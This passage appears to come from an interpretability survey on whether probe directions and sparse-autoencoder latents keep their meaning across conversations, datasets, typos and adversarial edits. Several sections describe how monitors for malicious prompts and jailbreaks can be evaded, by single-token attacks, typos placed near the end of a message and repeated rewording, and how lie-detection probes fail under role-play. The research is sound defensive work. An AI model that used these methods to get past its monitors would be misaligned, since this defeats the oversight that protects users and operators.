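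The design works like a DIF test in which the two groups are the same questions with and without a preceding conversation. The generic questions are the anchors, and the topic questions are the items being tested. The generic questions roughly kept their margin while the topic questions reversed, so the change depended on the questions' content. If both sets had reversed, the whole direction might have flipped, as it did on opposite day.

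The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage it got right:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Model identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The identity questions are doubtful anchors for the chakras conversation because "Are you a large language model?" is hardly neutral after the assistant has declared itself a god. Accuracy on these questions fell by 27 percentage points. The science questions are safer anchors. The researchers also chose the layer partly by how well the direction worked on generic questions after the conversations, which favors stable anchors. However, the conditions ranked in the same order at every layer where factuality was readable, so the choice of layer probably matters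 little.

The matching variable is also weaker for consciousness than for chakras, because the test counts one answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) as factual, which some people would dispute. The reversal also appeared in the chakras conversation, which was meant to provide clearer answers.

### What produces the reversal

Researchers can test features by running saved transcripts through a model instead of generating new conversations each time. Replaying the consciousness conversation through Gemma gave similar results to repeating the user's side and letting Gemma write its own replies.

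The model's role seems to matter more than the subject. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The margin changed much less when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one. It barely moved after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. The stories also differed from the conversations in length and wording, so they don't fully isolate the effect of role-play. A further turn in which the model criticized its own claims about chakras partly restored the margin.

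The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may adapt more to context, but the small model may also have followed the conversations less well. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal but answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not use those questions to test it.

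They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output. They used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". Adding it made the model say "yes" more often with no conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made the model say "no" more often. An intervention that works in one long context may therefore fail in another. Because the steering direction came from a different token, the experiment doesn't show whether the original factuality direction influences the model's answers.

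### Did the direction change its meaning?

On one reading, the direction meant "factual" at the start and came to mean something else during the conversation. On the other, it always meant something like "what this role would say", which agrees with the facts as long as the role is an honest assistant. The label "factual" would then be too broad, just as "dates" would be too broad for a latent that responds only to dates in encyclopedia articles.

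Lampinen and colleagues favor a role-play explanation, and the scripted argument supports it. The second reading could also explain why the opposite-day training did not prevent the reversal. Someone playing opposite day still knows the right answers and deliberately says the reverse, so the extra training examples would have taught the probe to ignore the demanded answer but not what a character believes.

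In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence, partly from the same model. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, then tested existing probes for truth and deception. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

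In the ordinary comparison, the true answers came from the plain assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. When both answers followed the same character prompt, one honesty probe's score fell from 0.98 to 0.20 on Gemma 3 27B. Another probe, trained on simple true and false statements, scored 0.67 in this test. In a different test, where a character privately believed that 7 × 6 is 13 but was free to answer either way, it scored 0.00 because it ranked the answers entirely by the character's belief.

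The researchers then added questions to that probe's training data in which the instructions called for the wrong answer. Its scores rose to 0.90 and 0.999. So Gemma contained a direction that mostly tracked factual truth through these role-plays, but training on the original examples had picked out a different one. This favors the second reading, that the probe was mislabeled from the start.

Von Klinski and colleagues used a short system prompt and a single reply, so their result leaves the question open for long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues had already included similar training examples and still saw a reversal. A probe can also pass several tests for confounding and still fail in another setting. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied scored at least 0.99 on all three confounding tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed a character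 prompt.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found evidence that the role explanation does not apply to every truth probe. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and compared two kinds of false statement on the same topics: those the figure would have believed, such as the belief of Darwin's contemporaries that light travels through an ether, and those the figure would have rejected. If the truth direction meant "what this role would say", the first kind should have moved to the true side. Prompting gave those statements a small advantage for all 15 figures, but they stayed close to the other falsehoods. A direction that separated the two kinds was almost orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

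This study put the statements in the user's turn, so the model was reading them rather than asserting them. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving them to the model's turn made no significant difference, but they did not test long conversations. Roles may also explain only part of the effect of context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of truth probes, found that even context irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed the probe's output.

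On balance, the second reading fits the direction in the conversation study better, although "what this role would say" is still only a candidate label. Researchers could test it by using roles that are right about some things and wrong about others, and rating each answer for both truth and agreement with the role. If the direction's score depended only on agreement with the role in every conversation, the direction would have kept its meaning. Whichever reading is right, someone using the direction to detect false statements would get wrong results after the chakras conversation.

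### From probe directions to latents

None of these experiments tested SAE latents, which researchers don't fit to a chosen concept. Lampinen and colleagues argue, however, that SAE users assume latents keep their meanings throughout a text. SAE training gives little reason to expect this. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), SAEs treat activations at different tokens as independent, although activations depend strongly on recent context.

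The closest study of latents is *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B assistants to judge factual statements after a neutral prompt, an instruction to be truthful or an instruction to be deceptive. The average latent values were similar under the neutral and truthful prompts but shifted under the deceptive one, and the researchers identified several latents that consistently switched.

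However, they selected these latents because their averages changed, without first giving them labels to test, so the result doesn't show a change in meaning. A latent for instructions to deceive should fire more when the prompt contains such an instruction, even if its meaning stays the same. The replay method could test whether labeled latents keep their meaning by appending the same rated passages to several saved conversations and measuring each latent's recall and false-alarm rate at different turns.

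### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers can test features across conversations or across prompt collections, which differ in many ways at once, including format, length, topic and source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much these differences affect classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Its benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including requests for harmful information, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an assistant reads, such as an email.

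Researchers usually test such a classifier with cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into training and test sets, so both sets contain prompts from every dataset. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the classifier trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on the one left out. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this test, which left 17. A logistic regression on activations from Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on the held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

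The first figure is misleading because six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. Identifying one of these datasets was therefore enough to tell whether a prompt was malicious. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from SAE latents with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

Part of the drop may come from pooling, since the 0.912 is calculated from the combined scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset left out. With mismatched scales, pooling can lower the AUC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts perfectly. But ranking was also poor within some datasets, with AUC ranging from 0.655 to 0.994 among those that had both kinds of prompt.

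A classifier that used SAE latents instead of raw activations did worse, with an AUC of 0.838 on the held-out datasets. The latents came from layer 27 and the raw activations from layer 31, but the layer doesn't explain the difference, because raw activations from layer 27 did about as well. The result may not hold for other models, since on Gemma 3 27B the SAE classifier was more accurate than the raw one (76.2% against 68.3%).

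### Why a falling weight is not a change in meaning

To find latents that helped only because of particular datasets, Fomin compared their weights in the classifier. Let $w_j$ be latent $j$'s weight when the classifier trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The latent's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means that no single dataset accounts for much of the weight. Fomin called a latent a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. On Llama, the share fell to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rose to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

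A latent can have low retention and still do exactly what its label says. Suppose a latent fires on every email and on nothing else, and a classifier uses it alone to predict whether a prompt is malicious. There are four datasets:

| Dataset | Malicious | Harmless | Latent fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, emails | 820 | 80 | All |
| B, emails | 180 | 120 | All |
| C, questions | 250 | 250 | None |
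| D, questions | 250 | 250 | None |

Without regularization, the latent's weight is the log-odds that an email is malicious minus the log-odds that a question is malicious. The weight is $\ln(1000/200) - \ln(500/500) = 1.61$ on all the data and falls to $\ln(180/120) = 0.41$ without dataset A. Leaving out B raises it to 2.33, and leaving out C or D doesn't change it. The retention is $0.41/1.61 = 0.25$, which makes the latent a shortcut. Yet the latent fires on all emails in both A and B, and the label "email" is correct in both. Its weight changes because the two datasets differ in how often emails are malicious.

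Weights can also fall because latents overlap. If two latents fire on nearly the same prompts, the classifier can divide weight between them in many ways, and removing a dataset may shift weight from one to the other. Something like this probably happened in Fomin's data. Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its average AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance.

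Retention can also fail to detect a real change in meaning. Suppose a latent fires on most attacks in every dataset except one, where it fires on none. Leaving that dataset out makes the latent look more useful, so its weight rises and the ratio exceeds 1. Retention is the smallest ratio, so a ratio above 1 can't lower it.

Retention still helps researchers avoid explaining a classifier's decision by a latent that matters in only one dataset, which was its original purpose. Checking whether a label holds requires a DIF test on the concept in the label. For a latent labeled "tells the model to ignore its safety rules", this means rating prompts from each dataset for that property. Matching on "malicious" would be too coarse, because it covers both hidden commands in emails and direct questions about explosives. If a dataset has no harmless prompts, researchers can add some in the same format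 to measure false alarms.

### SAE classifiers under covariate shift

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule for labeling them stays the same. Classifiers built on a few interpretable SAE latents generally transferred worse than logistic regression on the raw activations, although they might be expected to rely less on accidental details. The researchers used eight tasks on Gemma 2 9B, training the classifiers on ordinary data and testing them on 300 altered examples per task. Some alterations translated the text, others changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of tests of grammar and logic.

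The researchers then examined three tasks to find out why the SAE classifiers had done poorly on them. They first suspected that the classifiers relied on irrelevant latents, so they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on altered text by 0.02 in one task and 0.05 in another, while the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

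The relevant latents themselves often failed. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the classifier's best latent was described as representing mentions of living rooms. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English and did not fire on the French.

The label "mentions a living room" is too broad for this latent. The latent fails the invariance condition for that label, but may satisfy it for "contains the English words 'living room'". Anyone who writes a label from English text alone should note that in the label or test a few translations, which takes little work.

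Sometimes a better latent exists, but the search doesn't find it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* selected latents for detecting answerable questions using a single dataset of passages and questions. The best latent reached about 80% accuracy on that dataset, compared with about 90% for a probe on raw activations. Some of the selected latents also worked on equations with missing values but did poorly on a set of yes/no questions. Other latents at an earlier layer worked well on the yes/no questions, but the original search had not selected them. Combining more latents improved accuracy on the original dataset but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. It would be reasonable to search several datasets at once and keep at least one more for the final test.

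Later results are mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features for image models generalized better to unfamiliar images than the models' original representations. The study suggests that training the SAEs on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, may have made the classification task easier. Classifying images differs from applying a language-model latent to a new kind of text, but this result and Fomin's on Gemma 3 show that SAE classifiers don't always transfer worse than classifiers using the models' original representations.

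*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) identifies a difficulty that affects both methods. It tests classifiers on new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might include concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. If the model has at least as many dimensions as concepts, and gives each concept an independent direction, a linear classifier that works on the concepts can also work on the activations. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and a classifier that separated the training combinations may fail on the new one. A test set should therefore include the concept in combinations absent from the training data, such as an apology in code or a dangerous request in a recipe.

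## Testing features on typos and adversarial inputs

The tests described so far average results over passages drawn from a source. This is reasonable when the writers did not care whether a latent fires. But someone trying to get a dangerous request past a monitor can keep rewording the request until the latent does not fire. If a latent fires on 95% of the possible rewordings and its misses are independent, a person who tries 50 rewordings has a 92% chance ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) of finding at least one that it misses.

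A DIF test on successful attacks will make any latent with recall below 100% look biased, because the texts were chosen for its failures. It is more useful to measure how small a change makes the latent fail, and to check whether the concept is still present after the change.

### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a single token can alter an SAE's latents. They used SAEs for Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they chose 200 pairs of short, unrelated texts, such as a harmful instruction and a harmless one. They replaced one token of the first text or added one at the end, appended the words "The previous sentence is about", and read the latents at the last token. The attacks had four kinds of goal:

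| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code | Make the active latents differ from the original ones | Make them resemble those of the second text |
| Single latent | Switch off a highly active latent, or switch on one of the least active | Switch on a latent that is active only on the second text, or switch off one active only on the first |

For the whole code, the measure was the share of the most active latents that two texts had in common. On harmful instructions to Gemma 2 9B, one token reduced the overlap with the original text to about 20–30%. In the targeted setting, one token nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text, from a starting point below 30%. More than 60% of the selected single latents could be manipulated, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a latent off. Only the attempts to switch on the least active latents consistently failed, probably because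 many of those latents never fire on anything. These figures are averages over every position in the text, and a real attacker would have a larger effect by using only the best position.

Harmless changes also replace many latents. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) used 27 SAEs to compare the latents active on the same word before and after small changes to 1,000 prompts. The intersection ratio (shared latents divided by all latents active in either version) was 0.69 after punctuation changes, 0.78 after a word substitution, and between 0.36 and 0.39 after adding an irrelevant sentence or a wrapper such as "Prompt:". A ratio of 0.38 corresponds to about 55% on the measure that Li and colleagues used. One adversarial token therefore seems to replace a larger share of latents than an irrelevant sentence does, though the studies used different models and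 positions.

Some latents, such as one that represents formatted text, should change when a wrapper appears. The overlap of whole codes therefore doesn't test any particular label, so the results for single latents are more relevant here.

### Did the meaning stay the same?

A silent latent is a failure only if the altered text still contains the concept. Li and colleagues assume that small edits make small changes in meaning. If $d_x$ is the number of token edits between two texts and $d_c$ is the distance between their meanings, they assume that

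$$L_1\, d_x(x,x') \le d_c(x,x') \le L_2\, d_x(x,x')$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The left-hand inequality can't be right in general, because it implies that two texts with different wording never mean the same thing. The right-hand one is almost empty. If $D$ is the largest possible distance between two meanings, then setting $L_2 = D$ makes it true for any pair of texts, since different texts are at least one edit apart. The assumption is informative only if $L_2$ is small, and the paper does not estimate it.

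Changing one token can change what a text means. In Mei and Ma's example of a word substitution, "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert" becomes the same sentence about Olivia, and a latent for the name Maya should then switch off. Some of the texts that Li and colleagues used had only 5 to 10 tokens, and the attack could replace the word that carried the concept. If "bomb" became "cake", a latent for weapons should switch off, but the attack would count as a success. This probably explains only some of the successes, because many of the words that could be replaced are unimportant, and adding a token doesn't remove any of the original text.

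Li and colleagues also ran a gentler test in which a language model wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, but none of the selected single latents switched on or off. These were the most and least active latents, which are the hardest to flip, so the result may not hold for weakly active ones. Still, it suggests that strongly active latents usually survive small changes that preserve meaning. Researchers would need blind ratings of the altered texts, as in a DIF test, to learn how many of the adversarial successes were real failures.

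### Encoder, model or label

If raters agree that the concept is still there, the fault could be in the encoder's threshold, the model's own processing, or the label.

Li and colleagues blame the SAE because the attacks seemed to leave the model's representations intact. They trained probes on the raw activations to detect each dataset's broad category, such as harmful instructions. On the altered texts, the probes missed the category at most 4.5 percentage points more often than on the originals. This shows only that the broad topic was still readable. Each probe reads one direction, and the activations could have changed a great deal in others. They must have changed along some encoder directions, because the encoder is a fixed function of the activation. A strongly active latent can switch off only if the activation moves enough to lower its score or, in a TopK SAE, to let other latents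 outrank it.

Other evidence suggests that typos change the model's processing. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model on stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents fired. Typos also made larger models less accurate. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU benchmark fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. If typos affect the model's answers, some of the change in the latents may correctly reflect a change in how the model processes the text.

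The encoder's threshold matters most for latents that barely fire. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and recorded which latents stopped firing in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Among active latents closest to the cut-off, 94.1% stopped firing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Letting more latents fire on each input improved reconstruction but made rare latents less reliable. Rare latents kept firing on 64.5% of paraphrases with 32 active latents, and on 49.7% with 128.

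Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a training penalty for latents that fire on a text but rank too low on its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the figure for rare latents in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, but the gain was only 1.7 percentage points on a small Qwen model and zero on Gemma 2 9B. The threshold is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. A latent may also be close to the threshold because its concept is only weakly present, or because it responds to a word that the paraphrase removes. They averaged each text's activations into one vector before testing the latents, so their figures may not apply to a monitor that reads individual tokens.

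Sometimes a latent responds consistently to something other than what its label describes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took latents that seemed to represent reasoning and inserted a few of their most activating tokens into text without any reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. An attacker could keep such a latent inactive by avoiding those words, but the error would be in labeling it a reasoning latent. Automatic labels can also be too general. When Tian and colleagues included the labels in the instructions for writing new test passages, the passages activated the latents less often than when the instructions contained only examples.

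Researchers can often separate these explanations for a single failed text, starting with the latent's score before thresholding. With a threshold of 1, a fall from 1.02 to 0.98 suggests a threshold problem, while a fall to −3 does not. If the fall is large, they can train a probe for the exact concept in the label. If the probe still detects the concept in the activation, the model has kept it and the problem is in the latent or its label. If the probe fails too, the model may no longer represent the concept at that token.

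### Ordinary typing errors

Accidental typos can affect a monitor. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with their neighbors on the keyboard and measured how far the activation rotated. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the average rotation at the misspelled token was between 43° and 56°. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A typo near the end of a message is therefore much more harmful than an earlier one to a monitor that reads only the last token.

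To test this, they trained probes to detect malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets. They made an average of 3.3 character edits to each test message, mostly near the end, such as a typo in the last word or a missing period. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a linear probe on the last token detected 97.4% of malicious prompts before the edits and 85.4% after them. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so someone looking only at AUC would have missed most of the drop in detection.

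The table shows the loss of detection, in percentage points, for this probe and several alternatives. In the heavier test, every second word had a typo.

| What the probe reads | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
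| All tokens, keeping the highest values | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Last token, after training on typos | 3.7 | not reported |
| End of a fixed suffix | 0.6 | not reported |

The suffix is about 30 tokens of neutral text that the monitor adds after the user's message. The probe reads the activation at the end of the suffix, where the effect of the typos has faded, and the model then answers as if the suffix were not there. This worked better than training on typos and doesn't require guessing which typos will occur. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about it.

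They also checked whether the edits had changed the meaning. A language model compared 594 pairs of answers to original and misspelled prompts and judged that the answering model had understood the same request in 94.6% of them. But it rated only 76.6% of the pairs as equivalent, and most of the differences occurred with heavier typos. In one example, Llama refused to explain how to break into the Pentagon, but gave general information about its security when the same question was badly misspelled. If a latent labeled "about to refuse" did not activate on the misspelled version, its label would still be accurate.

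Unfamiliar datasets reduced detection more than typos did. On seven datasets left out of its training, the linear probe detected an average of only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even without typos. This was probably in part because it had learned dataset shortcuts. With the suffix, it detected 47.2%. None of these experiments used SAE latents, but a latent read at a single token depends on the same activations, so it would be worth testing whether reading more tokens or adding a suffix also helps with latents.

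### New attacks and new harmless traffic

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on some types of jailbreak often failed on others, with mean accuracy typically below 70%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps when it tested four detectors, all based on a model's internal signals, on twelve types of jailbreak. It also tested whether a fixed alarm threshold still works when the harmless messages change.

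They set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions, then tested it on harmless messages from real users. For MTK, which compares a prompt's path through the layers with those of known harmless and harmful prompts, the false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2% across four chat models. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, an upward shift of about half to one standard deviation is enough to produce this increase. Scalar invariance rules out this kind of shift. Some of MTK's harmless reference prompts came from the curated collection, which probably exaggerated the effect. But GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, did not use that collection and still gave between 7.8% and 30.4% false alarms.

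Resetting the thresholds on real users' messages brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors missed more attacks. A linear probe's average detection rate fell from 76–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model. The choice of threshold can greatly affect how well a detector catches a particular type of attack. On Llama 2, MTK detected 11% of one type at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. Its AUC for that type was 0.94, which does not show how much detection depends on the threshold.

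Adding examples of a missed attack can help detect it, but sometimes makes detection of other types worse. When the researchers added examples resembling one missed attack to MTK's reference set, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change worsened detection of both the missed attack and the other types. All the attacks were published ones that nobody had tuned against these detectors, so a determined attacker could probably evade detection more often.

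### What a robustness result supports

One successful attack shows that a label has an exception, provided raters confirm that the concept is still present. To estimate how common such exceptions are in ordinary text, researchers need a random sample. If a latent fires on all 300 randomly misspelled apologies, its miss rate on apologies misspelled in that way is probably below 1%, because a latent with a 1% miss rate would fire on all 300 only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}$).

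An unsuccessful attack gives no such bound, because the texts tried are not a random sample and a better search might succeed. Li and colleagues expect that more computing power would strengthen their attacks. Researchers who claim that a latent is robust should therefore report which edits they allowed, how many they tried and whether they could see the latent's value while searching.

A robust latent can also have an inaccurate label. For example, a latent that fires on every text would never miss an apology, however badly misspelled. A good test therefore needs edits that remove the concept as well as edits that preserve it. A latent labeled "apology" should keep firing when "I'm sorry I broke it" becomes "I'm sory I broke it", and stop when it becomes "I'm glad I broke it", although both edits change only one word.

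## Deciding what to do with a feature that fails

A latent that misses half of an assistant's apologies has failed its test, but it may still be usable. The right response depends on what went wrong:

| What the tests show | Response | What the response assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores moved equally on passages with and without the concept | Reset the alarm threshold | The latent separates the two kinds of passage as well as before |
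| The latent follows one concept in every source, but not the one in its label | Rewrite the label | The new label also holds on fresh passages |
| A probe finds the concept in the activations, but the dictionary reconstructs it badly | Refit the dictionary | The model represents the concept in a form an SAE can learn |
| No description predicts when the latent fires across sources | Drop the latent | Another measure of the concept is available |

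### Resetting a threshold or rewriting a label

Resetting a threshold takes the least work, but it can't restore a latent's lost ability to separate passages with the concept from those without it. Suppose a latent's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 on passages without the concept and 4 on passages with it. At an alarm threshold of 3, recall is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 0.13%. If both means rise by 1 in chats, the false-alarm rate increases to 2.3%, and raising the threshold to 4 restores the original rates. But if only the mean on passages with the concept changes, from 4 to 2, recall falls to 16% at the original threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1 would bring recall back to 84% but raise the false-alarm rate to 16%.

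A researcher therefore has to measure both kinds of passage before moving the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset their jailbreak detectors using only harmless messages, the detectors missed more attacks. The threshold also can't usefully be lowered past the point where the encoder sets scores to zero. To use a lower threshold, a monitor has to use the scores from before that step.

A researcher should rewrite a label when the latent is consistent but the label is wrong, as with the "living room" latent that fired only on the English words. The researcher should then test the new label on passages that weren't used to write it. Otherwise, someone who tries ten labels on the same failures will probably find one that fits by chance.

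Correcting a label may also show that the feature is less useful. If the "apology" latent responds mainly to personal apologies, "personal apology" is a better label, but a monitor for all apologies still needs another way to detect formulaic ones.

### What test developers do with a biased item

Psychometricians have three common ways to handle an item that works differently in two groups, and each requires a different assumption about the other items.

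Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén argued in 1989 that researchers can still compare groups when a few items fail. Under partial invariance, the loadings or intercepts of the failing items can differ between groups while the rest stay equal. The comparison of group averages then depends on the items held equal, so researchers must identify those items correctly. In principle, one invariant item besides the one that sets the scale is enough, but a comparison based on two items is fragile.

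A monitor that combines five latents could use the same approach. If one latent's offset has risen by 0.5 in chats, the monitor can subtract 0.5 from that latent when it processes chats and treat the other four as before. This only works if the source of the text can be identified. Markers make it easy to tell user messages from assistant replies, but it is hard to tell ordinary requests from disguised attacks.

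The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, does not require researchers to choose the invariant items in advance. It starts from a model in which every loading and intercept can differ, then chooses the groups' factor averages and variances to make the remaining differences between items as small as possible. Apart from weights for sample size, each difference $x$ costs

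$$f(x) = \sqrt[4]{x^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This is roughly the square root of the difference, so one large difference costs less than several small ones with the same total.

For example, suppose five latents for apology all have loadings of 1, and their average values rise by 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 in chats. If apologies are equally common in both sources, all five latents have changed, and the penalty is about 4.2. If the average level of apology is 0.5 higher in chats, only the fifth latent has changed, by 1.5, and the penalty is about 1.2. The alignment method selects the second explanation because its penalty is lower. That would be wrong if post-training had shifted four of the latents by the same amount, which independent ratings could show.

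Test developers can also remove a biased item, assuming the remaining items still cover the whole subject. People often rely on a single latent for a concept, so removing it may leave nothing that measures the concept. In that case, researchers can use the rated passages to train a probe on activations from both sources. The probe doesn't need a dictionary, but it should be tested on a third source.

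### Rotating a dictionary to fit new text

If the dictionary itself no longer fits, a researcher can change its directions. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without training when the text changes but the model stays the same.

The method begins with the second-moment matrix of the activations, $M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which activations are largest on average. Lim and colleagues call the space spanned by the top $r$ of them the active subspace. New text changes $M$ and can therefore rotate this subspace away from the directions the dictionary mainly uses, which are the top $r$ left singular vectors of $W_{\text{dec}}$. If $\Pi$ denotes the projection onto a subspace, the gap is

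$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

They prove two bounds. If the dictionary's subspace matched the old text's active subspace, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert_F,$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference between the $r$-th and the next eigenvalue of $M$. A small shift in the second moment therefore can't open a large gap, unless those two eigenvalues are nearly equal. The other bound concerns the projection loss $L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \Pi x\rVert^2$, the part of the activations that a projection leaves out:

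$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$. Any gap causes some avoidable loss, and closing the gap removes it.

In two dimensions with $r = 1$, suppose the old text has an average squared length of 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis. New text rotates this pattern by 30°, so the main direction becomes $(0.87, 0.50)$ and the gap is $\sqrt{2}\sin 30° = 0.71$. Projecting the new text onto the old direction loses 1.75 of its squared length on average, while projecting it onto the new direction loses 1. The difference is 0.75, and both sides of the second bound equal this value, $\tfrac{3}{2}\times 0.5 = 0.75$. The first bound on the gap is 1.41, twice the actual gap.

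The repair has two steps. The first replaces the dictionary with

$$\widetilde{W} = U_{\text{new}}\,T\,U_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}},$$

where the columns of each $U$ are the $r$ main directions of the new text or the dictionary. The matrix $T$ is a rotation or reflection chosen to keep $\widetilde{W}$ as close as possible to the old dictionary. This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

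Suppose the dictionary in the example has two latents with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its main direction is horizontal, so the first step keeps only the horizontal component of each latent, 0.8, and rotates it by 30°. Both latents now have the direction $(0.69, 0.40)$. The gap is zero, but the two latents' contributions are no longer distinguishable. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this step discards whatever the dictionary stores outside its top $r$ directions.

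The second step refits the decoder by least squares. The latents' values on the new text, $f_i$, stay fixed, and the refit minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert x_i - Wf_i - b\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{geom}}\lVert (I-\Pi_{\text{new}})W\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\lVert W-\widetilde{W}\rVert_F^2.$$

The first penalty shrinks components outside the new active subspace, and the second keeps the result close to the rotated dictionary. Suppose the first latent has a variance of 1 on the new text and is uncorrelated with the second. Least squares alone would give it a component of 1.2 along the new main direction and 0.6 at right angles to it. With $\lambda_{\text{pres}} = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{geom}} = 2$, the components become $(1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.0$ and $0.6/4 = 0.15$. The final dictionary is a weighted average of the two steps' results, with the weight chosen on held-out activations.

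### How well the rotation works

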